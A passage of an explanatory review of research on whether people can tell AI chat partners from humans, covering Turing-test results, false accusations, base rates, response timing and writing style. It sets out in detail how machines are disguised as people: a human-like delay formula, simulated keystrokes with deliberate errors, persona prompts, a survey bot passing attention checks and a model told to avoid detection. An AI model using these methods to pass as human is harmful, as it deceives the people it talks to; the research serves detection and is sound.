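They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

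A judge who is always right scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. Verdicts with the lowest confidence rating count as undecided. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives a score of 0.03. The score for the 178 individual rounds was −0.02.

The two researchers then sorted the rounds according to what each judge's decision was based on:

| Basis of the decision | Rounds | Identification ratio |
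|---|---|---|
| Selfhood: memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language: slang, grammar, spelling, phrasing | 58 | −0.35 |
| Technical: known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situation: the body, the senses, the surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequence: consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did worse than guessing when they relied on language, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They gave it as a reason in 23 rounds, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine's answer, which had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, said not to worry so much about what others think. The person's answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge thought the machine's answer was the person's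 because of its style.

The judges' assumption has some basis. In earlier games where people pretended to belong to a group, such as a community with its own slang, language was the most reliable way to expose them, because human outsiders find it hard to pick up local speech. ChatGPT 5.2 evidently did not, so judging by language worked in its favour.

Thirty-six games are too few to show that Finnish judges can't identify the model. The true ratio for final verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the top of that range judges would be right about two times in three. But the results make it very unlikely that judges could identify this model nearly every time, as they could with some older models.

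The evidence that language misled judges is stronger than the evidence for the better strategies, which is weak. The language result held up when the analysis allowed for each judge contributing several rounds. The ratio of 0.29 for technical reasons amounts to about seven more right answers than wrong ones, which could be chance. The result for selfhood was statistically significant, but the test seems to have compared it with the other strategies, including one that did very badly. Sorting the rounds by strategy was also partly subjective, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of them.

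In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their three-party study, Jones and Bergen (2025) also found that judges cited style more often than any other kind of reason, but did better when they tried to override the model's instructions. The studies differ on personal questions, which were slightly useful in Finland but among the least useful in the American games. Finnish judges who relied on selfhood at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is relying on a useful cue.

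### When people take a person for a machine

A judge who relies on bad cues will also mistake real people for machines. Researchers call this the confederate effect, after the "confederates" who play the hidden humans in Turing-test contests. It is the reverse of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human qualities to a simple program.

People mistook humans for machines before language models existed. In 2003 the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, took place at the University of Surrey with two hidden humans, a man and a woman. Two judges rated the woman as definitely a machine, two gave the man the same rating, and one judge gave it to both. The chatbots of the time were easy to recognise by today's standards, so the judges' idea of how a person chats must have been too narrow to include these two people.

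In a three-party test, the judge mistakes the human for the machine every time the machine wins, and GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games. Participants in the group chats of Di Maio and colleagues failed to recognise about a third of the humans as human. In the teams that Yan and colleagues studied, participants called people AI in 28% of judgements, and they typically explained these false accusations with words such as "repeating" and "script".

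Outside experiments, the evidence consists mostly of complaints. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, lists online discussions, including one entitled "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI". The mistake is plausible, because many call-centre workers follow a script and have to stay polite whatever the caller says. However, nobody seems to have measured how often it happens, and the title of one discussion can't show that.

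On social media, people who call someone a bot may not believe the account is automated. In *You are a Bot!*, the first large study of bot accusations on Twitter, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) found that users mostly meant the word as an insult, a way of denying that the other person was human. They warn researchers against treating such accusations as evidence of automation. The same caution applies to readers who see several users in a thread call someone a bot.

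### How much an accusation is worth

False accusations matter more when machines are rare. Suppose that 10% of the partners someone meets online are machines, and that this person judges them as accurately as the participants in the team study did. Out of 1,000 partners, 100 are machines and 900 are people. The judge says "AI" to about 32 of the machines (0.317 × 100) and about 248 of the people (0.276 × 900). The share of accusations that are right is:

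32 / (32 + 248) ≈ 11%

Before the conversation, the chance that a partner was a machine was 10%. An "AI" verdict raised it only to 11%, so nearly nine in ten partners judged to be machines were people.

Better judges face the same difficulty. The table compares the participants in the team study with the even-handed and reluctant hypothetical judges from the earlier table, whose sensitivity is much higher.

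| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "AI" verdicts that are right if 50% are machines | If 10% are machines | If 1% are machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the team study | 0.317 | 0.276 | 53% | 11% | 1% |
| Even-handed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| Reluctant | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 31% | 4% |

When 10% of partners are machines, about four in five of the even-handed judge's accusations are wrong. The reluctant judge makes fewer false accusations and so is right more often when saying "AI", but misses more machines.

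If 10% of partners are machines and a judge catches 81% of them, nine in ten of the judge's accusations will be right only if the judge wrongly accuses no more than 1% of the people. In the text studies described so far, the only human judges who come close to that are those who faced GPT-3.5 in the live test by Zhang and colleagues.

These calculations assume that people judge the same way however common machines are. In practice, someone who thinks machines are rare will probably accuse fewer partners, which lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the share of accusations that are correct. Someone who has just read an alarming article about bots will accuse more partners, with the opposite effects.

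### Does a warning help?

Participants in the team study were told about the agents only after it ended. A warning might have made them look more closely, but it might also have made them accuse more teammates, human and agent alike, of being machines. That would raise hits and false alarms together and leave d′ unchanged.

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) report an experiment in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days in November 2026. The consent form told all of them that AI agents might take part, but only six of the threads had any. Afterwards, 61% of students in the all-human threads said they thought someone in their thread was an AI, compared with 66% in threads with plain AI agents and 64% in threads with agents that had a persona.

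If the task is to tell threads with agents from threads without them, those answers give a d′ of about 0.1, almost the same as in the team study. There were cues to notice, such as the fact that only 7% of the plain agents' comments used words like "I" or "my" in a discussion about people's own memories of Thanksgiving.

The 61% can't be attributed to the warning alone. Every student received it, so there is no unwarned group for comparison. Each thread also had about 24 students, and suspecting somebody in a crowd is easier than suspecting one particular teammate. The students had come to talk about Thanksgiving, and a line in a consent form may not have prompted anyone to test the others.

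People did much better in the group chats of Di Maio and colleagues, where they knew from the start that they had to find the humans. But those chats used small models, and judges in three-party tests, who also know what they are looking for, still often mistake GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human. Knowing that a machine may be present seems to help when it leads people to ask better questions that the machine can't answer.

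### Experience, practice and rewards

General familiarity with AI has done little to help people recognise machines in text conversations. It had no consistent effect in the three-party games or the team study. Most people who signed up for the Finnish test used language models at least monthly, yet nearly half the judges trusted colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Familiarity may help more with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners with the most AI experience were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those with the least.

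Repeated play could even make judges less accurate. Jones and Bergen found that the number of games a judge had completed was related to accuracy among online workers, but not among students. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, interpret those results as showing that judges got worse over time. They suggest that a judge who catches one machine expects the next to behave the same way, and is misled when it is a different model. This could plausibly happen wherever people meet many different systems, but an effect found in only one of two groups is weak evidence for it.

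Rahimov and colleagues blame much of people's poor performance on the design of the tests. They compared two designs using the same models. In the simple version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a fixed payment. In the enhanced version, they chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, after passing a short quiz on the instructions. If the judge was right, the judge and the hidden human each earned $1.00 instead of $0.50. People were significantly better at telling the two apart in the enhanced version.

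The experiment can't show whether the money made the difference, because the enhanced version also gave judges more time, a human for comparison and a partner with a reason to help them, and it used a quiz to remove inattentive people. In the simple version, every partner was a machine, so judges could not mistake a person for one. That version therefore has no false-alarm rate, and a judge who always said "AI" would have had a perfect score.

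Feedback on each answer is more promising than general experience, at least for written texts. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each choice whether they were right identified the AI-written text 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who were not told. Several people without feedback, but none with it, were consistently wrong, probably because they were following a rule that was backwards. Feedback may therefore help most by getting people to abandon a bad cue, such as colloquial Finnish. However, the readers Zhang and colleagues trained on conversations improved only slightly, so it is uncertain how well feedback works for chat.

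The best sign that people can learn to spot AI in live chat comes from children. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students at a summer camp played a game in groups of three. Each student had an AI double, run on the small model GPT-4o mini, that claimed to be that student and copied their way of writing. After each 100-second round of chat, the students voted on whom to remove. The share of their votes that went to AI players rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, even though the students had given the researchers more personal information and the doubles had become more like them.

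These percentages overstate how well students could identify AI players. At the start of a game, three of the five players a student could vote for were AI, so random voting would be right 60% of the time. Students could also recognise their own double easily, because it was claiming to be them. They discussed their votes in the chat, so one perceptive player could improve everyone's score. In a simple comparison of the two days, a difference this large would occur by chance 10% of the time, though a fuller analysis of 215 votes found a significant improvement.

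The students' behaviour changed more clearly than their scores. Messages that drew on something the AI could not know rose from 3% of the total on the first day to 15% on the second, while irrelevant or chaotic messages fell from 38% to 9%. One student asked what colour the wall was, and also asked how many people were in the chat. The AI counted all six players, though only three were people. In interviews, students said it was unsettling when the doubles began to use slang that nobody had taught them, and one decided to stop using slang.

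These students had found a better approach than judging by style, but it depended on their being in the same room, where any of them could check an answer about the wall. Someone chatting with a stranger online can ask the same question but has no way of knowing whether the answer is true.

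## Response speed, typing and pauses

Someone chatting with a stranger online can't check most of the stranger's answers, but can notice how long they take. Timing provides four cues:

- the delay before a reply arrives
- how closely the delay matches the length of the reply
- how much the delay varies from one message to the next
- the visible process of typing, pausing and correcting, in apps that show it

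A long reply that arrives very quickly is strong evidence of a machine, since a person typing 40 words a minute needs five minutes to write 200 words. A slow reply reveals less, because a machine's messages can be delayed. The main exception is pasting, as when a support worker sends a saved answer or someone on a dating site sends a paragraph that a chatbot wrote. Jones and Bergen blocked pasting in their chat window, so an instant paragraph would have identified the sender as a machine if they had not also delayed the machines' messages.

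A slow reply is very weak evidence that a partner is human. If 10% of partners are machines, and half of these reply instantly while the other half wait as long as a person would, a slow reply lowers the chance that the partner is a machine from 10% to about 5%. If all the machines wait, the chance stays at 10%. Machines set up to deceive people are also the most likely to wait.

### Calculating a human delay

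Jones and Bergen's software held back each machine's message for a time that depended on how much a person would have had to read and type. In seconds, the rule was:

delay = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The 1 is a minimum delay. The next term simulates typing time, at about 0.3 seconds per character on average, and the one after it simulates reading time, at about 0.03 seconds per character on average. Both rates vary slightly at random. Thinking time comes from a right-skewed gamma distribution, so most values are short and a few are much longer.

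For a 25-character reply to a 60-character message, the average delay is:

1 + (0.3 × 25) + (0.03 × 60) + (2.5 × 0.25) = 1 + 7.5 + 1.8 + 0.6 ≈ 11 seconds

This assumes the gamma distribution has a shape of 2.5 and a scale of 0.25, so thinking time averages about 0.6 seconds. If 0.25 is instead the rate, thinking time averages 10 seconds and the whole delay about 20 seconds.

Typing accounts for most of the delay. At five characters to a word, 0.3 seconds per character is 40 words a minute. A three-letter answer to the same message would take about 4 seconds, while a reply at the 300-character limit would take about 93, nearly a third of a five-minute game. The persona prompt mentioned the delay and included an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters. Terse replies therefore kept the delay short as well as suiting the model's character.

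The rule does less to imitate human variability. If the random variation in the typing and reading rates has a standard deviation of a tenth of the average, about 95% of replies in the worked example would take between 9 and 13 seconds. Thinking time also doesn't depend on the question, so the model would pause about as long before naming its favourite colour as before describing its worst memory, if the messages were the same length. People probably vary more, because they hesitate over hard questions and get distracted. But a judge who sees only a few replies is unlikely to notice that a partner's delays are too regular.

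Humanlike timing does not make a machine convincing on its own. ELIZA's messages had the same kind of delay as GPT-4.5's, and judges still identified ELIZA as a machine in 77% of games. Every machine in the experiment had the delay, so the results can't show how much it helped GPT-4.5.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) use a simpler timing rule in *Who are you?*. Their system imitates a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. It waits about 10 seconds and then types at 40 words a minute, so a 25-character reply takes about 17 seconds. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. Again, the result doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of everything else the system imitated.

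*Dyadic* (2026) describes a platform for conversation research that lets researchers set how long an AI participant waits before replying. The delay can be fixed, for example at two seconds, or random. Two seconds is plausible for "yes" but not for a 100-word paragraph, and a random delay is less regular but still does not grow with the length of the reply. A judge could expose either setting by asking for a long answer, but that would not work against Jones and Bergen's rule.

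### When people know the partner is a chatbot

In most experiments on delays, participants were told that they were dealing with a chatbot. The results therefore show how people feel about a known machine, and provide little evidence on whether a delay would make someone mistake a machine for a person.

Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster is Not Always Better*, compared two versions of a customer-service chatbot in an online experiment. One replied almost instantly, while the other delayed its replies, taking longer when the reply or the message before it was more complex. Participants found the delayed version more human and more satisfying, and felt more "social presence", a sense of human contact.

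Four years later, much the same team found that this depended on experience. For *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 people from a student pool ask a chatbot about mobile phone plans. It replied either within about 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated social presence on a seven-point scale:

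| Participants | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used a chatbot | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Averaged across all participants, the delay made almost no difference because the two effects cancelled out. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that newcomers expected a chatbot to reply at a person's pace, while experienced users expected it to reply instantly. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who have never used a chatbot must be much rarer now. If this explanation is right, a delay would make an openly identified chatbot feel less personal to most of today's users.

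The instructions in the 2022 experiment told participants that their partner was a chatbot. Zhou and Hu (2024) point out in *Beyond Words* that participants in earlier studies of delays also knew this. A high score for social presence therefore means that participants found the machine warmer, not that they mistook it for a person. Someone who finds a slow chatbot irritating might still assume that a stranger who replies slowly is human.

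People can also take a delay as a sign of thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 online participants an AI assistant for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. The assistant's first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, although the same model wrote all of them. Many attributed the wait to deliberation, but long waits sometimes caused frustration or doubts about reliability.

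Even with the 20-second wait, anyone watching this assistant's answers appear would have known that nobody was typing them. Once an answer began, the text came at 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or roughly 1,100 words a minute.

Delays also make people slightly less likely to keep talking to an ordinary chatbot. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed records of everyday use of a chatbot, in which people sent another message after about 39% of replies. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, that share was 1.4 percentage points lower for the second-fastest tenth and 2.2 points lower for the slowest. These small effects give companies a commercial reason to keep openly identified chatbots fast, whereas someone passing a machine off as a person has a reason to slow its replies.

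### Typing indicators, hesitation and errors

Many messaging apps show moving dots while the other person is typing. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) review research on these indicators in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*. People chatting with other people prefer seeing an indicator to waiting without one. In chats with a bot, an indicator increased new users' sense of social presence. But the dots are poor evidence of a person because software can display them for any length of time.

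Seeing text appear letter by letter gives a judge more evidence, but software can imitate human typing too. Zhou and Hu's chatbot varies its typing speed, pauses before some words, and deletes, inserts or replaces text. In a preliminary experiment, participants tried three versions that generated their text in the same way. One typed quickly without stopping, one hesitated, and one both hesitated and corrected itself.

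Participants liked the version with corrections best, describing it as natural and thoughtful. Many found the fast version unreal because of its speed. The version they liked least hesitated but made no corrections, and they called it "dumb" and "robotic". Pausing evidently isn't enough to make a machine seem human, but a correction may help by giving the pause an apparent reason.

Zhou and Hu randomly chose most of the text to change, whereas people usually go back to fix a mistake or soften a remark. A careful observer might notice that the corrections served no purpose, but the experiment did not test this because participants were comparing chatbots, not trying to tell whether they were talking to one.

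According to Zhou and Hu, most earlier studies found that typing errors made a chatbot seem less human, but judges in Turing tests have given a typo as a reason for thinking that a witness was human. What people already believe about the partner probably explains much of the difference. A misspelling looks like a fault in the program to someone who has been told that the partner is a chatbot, but suggests a person typing to someone who is undecided. A few people may suspect a person even when they have been told otherwise, as some participants did in the 2020 experiment when a supposed AI made typing errors. Deliberate errors could therefore help a disguised machine but make an openly identified one look worse.

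There is much less evidence about delays when people don't know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In *AI or Human?* (2025), 34 participants interacted with a robot and judged whether a person or an AI was operating it. The researchers delayed the AI's responses to mimic human response times. Participants chose "response too slow" as a reason 53 times for the AI and 37 times for the person.

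The delay may have been so long that it gave the AI away instead of disguising it. But if participants met both operators equally often, a gap of this size could be due to chance. The counts also don't show whether participants took slowness as a sign of the AI or of the person. In the team study by Yan and colleagues, people wrongly took slow replies as a sign of a person.

None of these experiments measures how much timing contributes to detection. Measuring this would require a Turing test in which the same model answered some judges instantly and others after a human-like delay.

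### Gaps between turns in speech

In spoken conversation, slow replies are more likely to reveal a machine. Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared ten languages and found that the gap between a question and its answer averages about 200 milliseconds. People can't work out a reply that quickly, so they start preparing it while the other person is still talking. Some answers begin before the question ends.

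Many voice systems can't reply quickly because they wait until the person stops talking, turn the speech into text, generate a reply and then turn it into sound. Although software can always add a delay, it can't remove the time its own processing requires. A long gap before a reply can therefore be evidence of a machine in speech, but it is hardly evidence in text.

Maslych and colleagues tested virtual characters that worked this way. Even when the characters replied as soon as they could, they took 1.5 seconds on average, more than seven times the usual human gap. Participants in virtual reality spoke to nine characters, with delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem less responsive and worsened the overall experience, and participants found delays beyond 4 seconds especially hard to tolerate.

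The researchers also tried two ways of filling the wait. In some conversations, the character made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see...", which made it seem quicker to respond, especially when the delay was long. In others, a rotating icon and a processing sound made no significant difference. Participants knew that the characters were virtual, so the study didn't test detection. But software could easily cover a suspicious silence this way, because it can play a filler before it has generated an answer. These characters chose from only six phrases, though, and a caller who heard the same one before every answer might find the repetition suspicious.

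Systems that process sound directly can respond much faster. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, the company reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 and 5.4 seconds for its earlier voice systems. That is close to the human average, but the pauses could still fall in different places, since a person may answer a simple question at once and hesitate over an awkward one.

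Some people can still recognise a machine by its lag. In the calls described in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers did not tell participants at the start that their partner was an AI. One participant who realised within ten seconds explained, "It was super laggy." Others mentioned the face or the voice. People on a bad connection also answer late, so lag is better evidence when the call is otherwise clear.

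### Typing as a security check

Someone in a text chat normally sees only the finished message, but a website can record every keystroke. Researchers who run online surveys use these records to look for machines.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys on its own. It gives each imaginary respondent an age, education, income and home state, and stores earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It also imitates how a person takes a survey by varying the time it spends reading each page with the respondent's education, moving the mouse like a person, and typing one key at a time with errors and corrections.

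The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Sensible answers therefore no longer prove that a person gave them. Because the checks measured only the program's answers, they don't show whether its simulated typing would get past software designed to examine typing.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested typing directly. Their software flagged respondents who typed unusually fast or evenly, used too few keystrokes for the text they submitted, or pasted text in ways that people normally don't. Of the 12 tests they tried, this one was the most effective:

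| Who completed the survey | Flagged by the typing test |
|---|---|
| 211 people, in person | 0% |
| Three commercial AI agents, working alone | 100% |
| The same agents with human help | 63% to 100%, depending on the agent |
| Six agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them | 0% |

The result for the 211 people is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4%, which is still far below the rates of most human judges in text conversations. The software could also look for unnaturally even typing, which a chat partner has almost no way to notice.

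Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's prompt and detected every one that worked alone. But a prompt only tells a model how to behave, and Westwood's program has a separate part that controls the keyboard and mouse, so the results don't show whether his simulated typing would avoid detection.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't check his claims. They also object that he never tested whether his program could keep an account on a real survey platform, where the operator can compare a respondent's behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the argument, but the limit they identify in Westwood's test is real.

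A typing test can also flag people as machines. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 participants on Prolific to catch people who had a chatbot write their answers, looking for pasted text and for long answers with too few keystrokes. Such a person's keystroke record can look much like a machine's. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ran their typing test on seven survey platforms, it flagged between 1.5% and 37% of respondents, some of whom may have been people who pasted text.

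Unusual response times are even weaker evidence. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected from the pattern of response times that bots had entered one of their experiments. Chetverikov, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. In their reply, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the timing did not establish that bots had taken part, but they maintained their broader warning because they had made bots that could complete such experiments using prompts alone.

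The agent that beat every test Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used on it took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The time and expense would deter anyone hoping to make money from surveys, but would matter much less to a fraudster who expected to take thousands of dollars from one victim. Most people in a chat also have no record of the other party's keystrokes to check.

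## Wording, punctuation and tone

The writing in a chat partner's messages provides four types of cue:

- Surface form: spelling mistakes, capital letters, punctuation and message length
- Word choice: words that a writer uses unusually often, such as "delve" or "crucial"
- Sentence and paragraph patterns: habits of construction, such as listing things in threes or ending with an offer of help
- Social tone: politeness, readiness to agree, and how much the feeling varies from one message to the next

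Suppose someone writes "ugh landlord put the rent up again" and receives this reply:

> I'm so sorry to hear that — rent increases can be really stressful. It's not just about the money, it's about feeling secure in your home. It's crucial to check your lease, research local rent rules, and talk to your landlord. Would you like help drafting a message?

| Part of the reply | Type of cue | Why it might suggest an AI assistant |
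|---|---|---|
| The long dash after "that" | Surface form | Most keyboards have no key for it |
| 47 words without a slip, in answer to seven | Surface form | Friends usually text briefly and carelessly |
| "crucial" | Word choice | Assistants overuse it |
| "It's not just about the money, it's about…" | Sentence pattern | Assistants often correct a claim that nobody made |
| "check…, research…, and talk…" | Sentence pattern | Assistants often list three things |
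| "Would you like help…?" | Paragraph pattern | Assistants often end with an offer |
| "I'm so sorry to hear that" | Social tone | The sympathy is prompt, polite and rather formal |

None of these cues is conclusive, because a courteous housing adviser could have written the same reply, and a model with a suitable persona prompt could have written "again?? didnt he do that in march".

### Where an assistant's habits come from

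A language model first learns to continue any kind of text, from legal notices to teenagers' messages. Developers then train it to be an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and choose the better one, and a preference model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If the people slightly prefer answers that sound organised and considerate, the assistant may end up sounding that way nearly all the time.

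Preference models can also mispredict what people like. In tests reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they rated structured answers higher 89.5% of the time and wordy ones higher 60.1% of the time. Across all the habits tested, their ratings differed from the majority human preference in 39.4% of comparisons.

Human feedback may also explain why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the overuse came from the models' design, their method of choosing words or their original training text, but did not settle whether human feedback was the cause. A later study of a Llama model, cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), links the overuse to human feedback more directly. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that feedback is also the main reason for sentences like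 "it's not just X, it's Y", and that advertising copy and motivational posts in the training text are another source.

These habits differ between products because they depend on how a company trains its model. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics and counted the em dashes, the long dashes many people now associate with AI. For comparison, he also counted them in eight published essays by people.

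| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.5 |
| People, on average | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0 |

The average essayist used em dashes more often than GPT-5.4 or Llama, so a reader who took them as a sign of a machine would have suspected the essayist more than either model. The essayists ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, and at least one used more than any of the models. Frequent em dashes are therefore typical of only some models, and models from the same company can differ.

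AI products also have a habitual social tone. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails that language models and people wrote while playing the same game. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the people's varied much more, and some were curt or annoyed. When a model rewrote a person's email, the tone became more like that of the models' own emails. A polite, even-toned message may therefore come from a person who used an AI system to polish it.

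### Before ChatGPT

People had firm ideas about how machines write before most of them had used a language model. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested those ideas in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2023), in which 4,600 participants read short profiles of Airbnb hosts, dating-site users and freelancers. In the main experiments, half of the profiles were real and half came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, early OpenAI models that the researchers had trained on similar profiles.

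Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. A bonus for accuracy made no difference, and neither did telling people after each profile whether they had been right. But they agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they must have shared some rules. The researchers worked out what the rules were by comparing features of the profiles with participants' suspicions and with the truth:

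| Feature of the profile | Cue use: odds that a reader suspected AI | Cue validity: odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ×1.08 | ×1.47 |
| Nonsense | ×1.11 | ×1.23 |
| Grammatical errors | ×1.05 | ×0.85 |
| Long words | ×1.03 | ×0.78 |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | ×0.95 | ×1.13 |
| First-person words, such as "my" | ×0.93 | no clear link |
| Words about family | ×0.91 | no clear link |

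Readers were right to treat repetition and nonsense as signs of a machine, but they gave these features too little weight. A simple rule based on the two would have been right 58.8% of the time. Readers also took contractions as a sign of a human writer, although the models used more of them than people did. Mentions of family and the use of "I" and "my" made a profile seem human too, but the models wrote that way just as often as people.

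Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these mistakes. They trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human. Without improving the language models, they generated many new profiles and kept the fifth that the software scored highest. New readers took 65.7% of the selected profiles for human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because repetition and nonsense were faults of early models. People's trust in casual language has lasted longer, and still misled judges in the Finnish test in 2026. Jakesch and colleagues suggested giving AI systems a recognisable "accent" in their writing, so that people's intuitions would be right more often.

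### What experienced readers notice

Some people can recognise AI writing very accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each from the same headline, subheading and target length.

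In the first round of 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI-written articles as AI, and about 52% of the human-written ones, a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used them for writing labelled 93% of the AI-written articles as AI and only 3% of the human-written ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The first group was nearly as confident as the second (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4).

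The five experienced readers then judged four more rounds, which included articles from other models and attempts to disguise machine writing. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

Their explanations mentioned these kinds of clue most often:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the readers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" |
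| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only… but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | A complete absence of errors |
| Originality | 24% | Safe phrasing, without humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22% | Every expert speaking in the same formal voice |
| Clarity | 20% | Explaining too much |

The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which fancy words the models favoured. One reader noticed that the models kept reusing the same names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

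In the last round, Russell and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guide based on the readers' lists of clues and told it to avoid detection. The panel still judged all 60 articles correctly, though the readers were less confident. The model used fewer of the suspicious words, but other patterns remained, such as giving people titles like "Dr." more often than journalists do.

The majority verdict hides large differences between the readers. One of them caught only 5 of the 30 articles that o1-pro wrote without the guide and none of those it wrote with the guide. This reader had started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, the same mistake that Jakesch and colleagues had found. Another reader mistook 30% of the human authors for machines in one round. The rest of the panel could outvote these two, but someone chatting with a stranger usually has to judge alone.

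The results from five readers show that such skill exists, but not that frequent use produces it. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. People may learn more about the patterns in AI-written text by editing it for a living than from general chatbot use, which gave Jones and Bergen's judges no consistent advantage.

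### Why chat gives a reader less to go on

An article also contains far more evidence than a short chat. When cues are independent and equally useful, d′ grows with the square root of their number. Suppose that an 800-word article allows a d′ of 3.3 and that the evidence is spread evenly through it. A chat partner who sends four messages of six words each provides only 24 words, so the d′ falls to:

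3.3 × √(24 / 800) ≈ 0.57

An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would classify about 61% of partners correctly. The real figure could be lower, because many of the readers' clues can't appear in 24 words. A short chat has no closing paragraph or quoted experts, and a habit such as listing things in threes appears only when there are enough things to list.

Edited news articles follow similar conventions, so one that departs from them stands out. People's chat messages vary much more, from fully punctuated sentences to lower-case fragments, so a machine can pass as human more easily in chat. For this reason, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that researchers should judge how human a text is only against other texts of the same kind, such as news or conversation.

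Russell and colleagues mostly tested the models' default style. A persona prompt that specifies slang and very short messages removes several kinds of clue. A judge can ask for a long answer to get more text, but a model playing a bored teenager can refuse.

### Differences that remain after tuning

Software can find stylistic differences between human and AI writing even in very short texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a program to distinguish these replies from real ones.

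When the models had only a description of the user's interests and way of writing, the program was right at least 85% of the time. The researchers tried several ways of making the replies more human:

- The description itself made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply.
- Ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the program's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.
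- Relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by a further 2 to 10 points.
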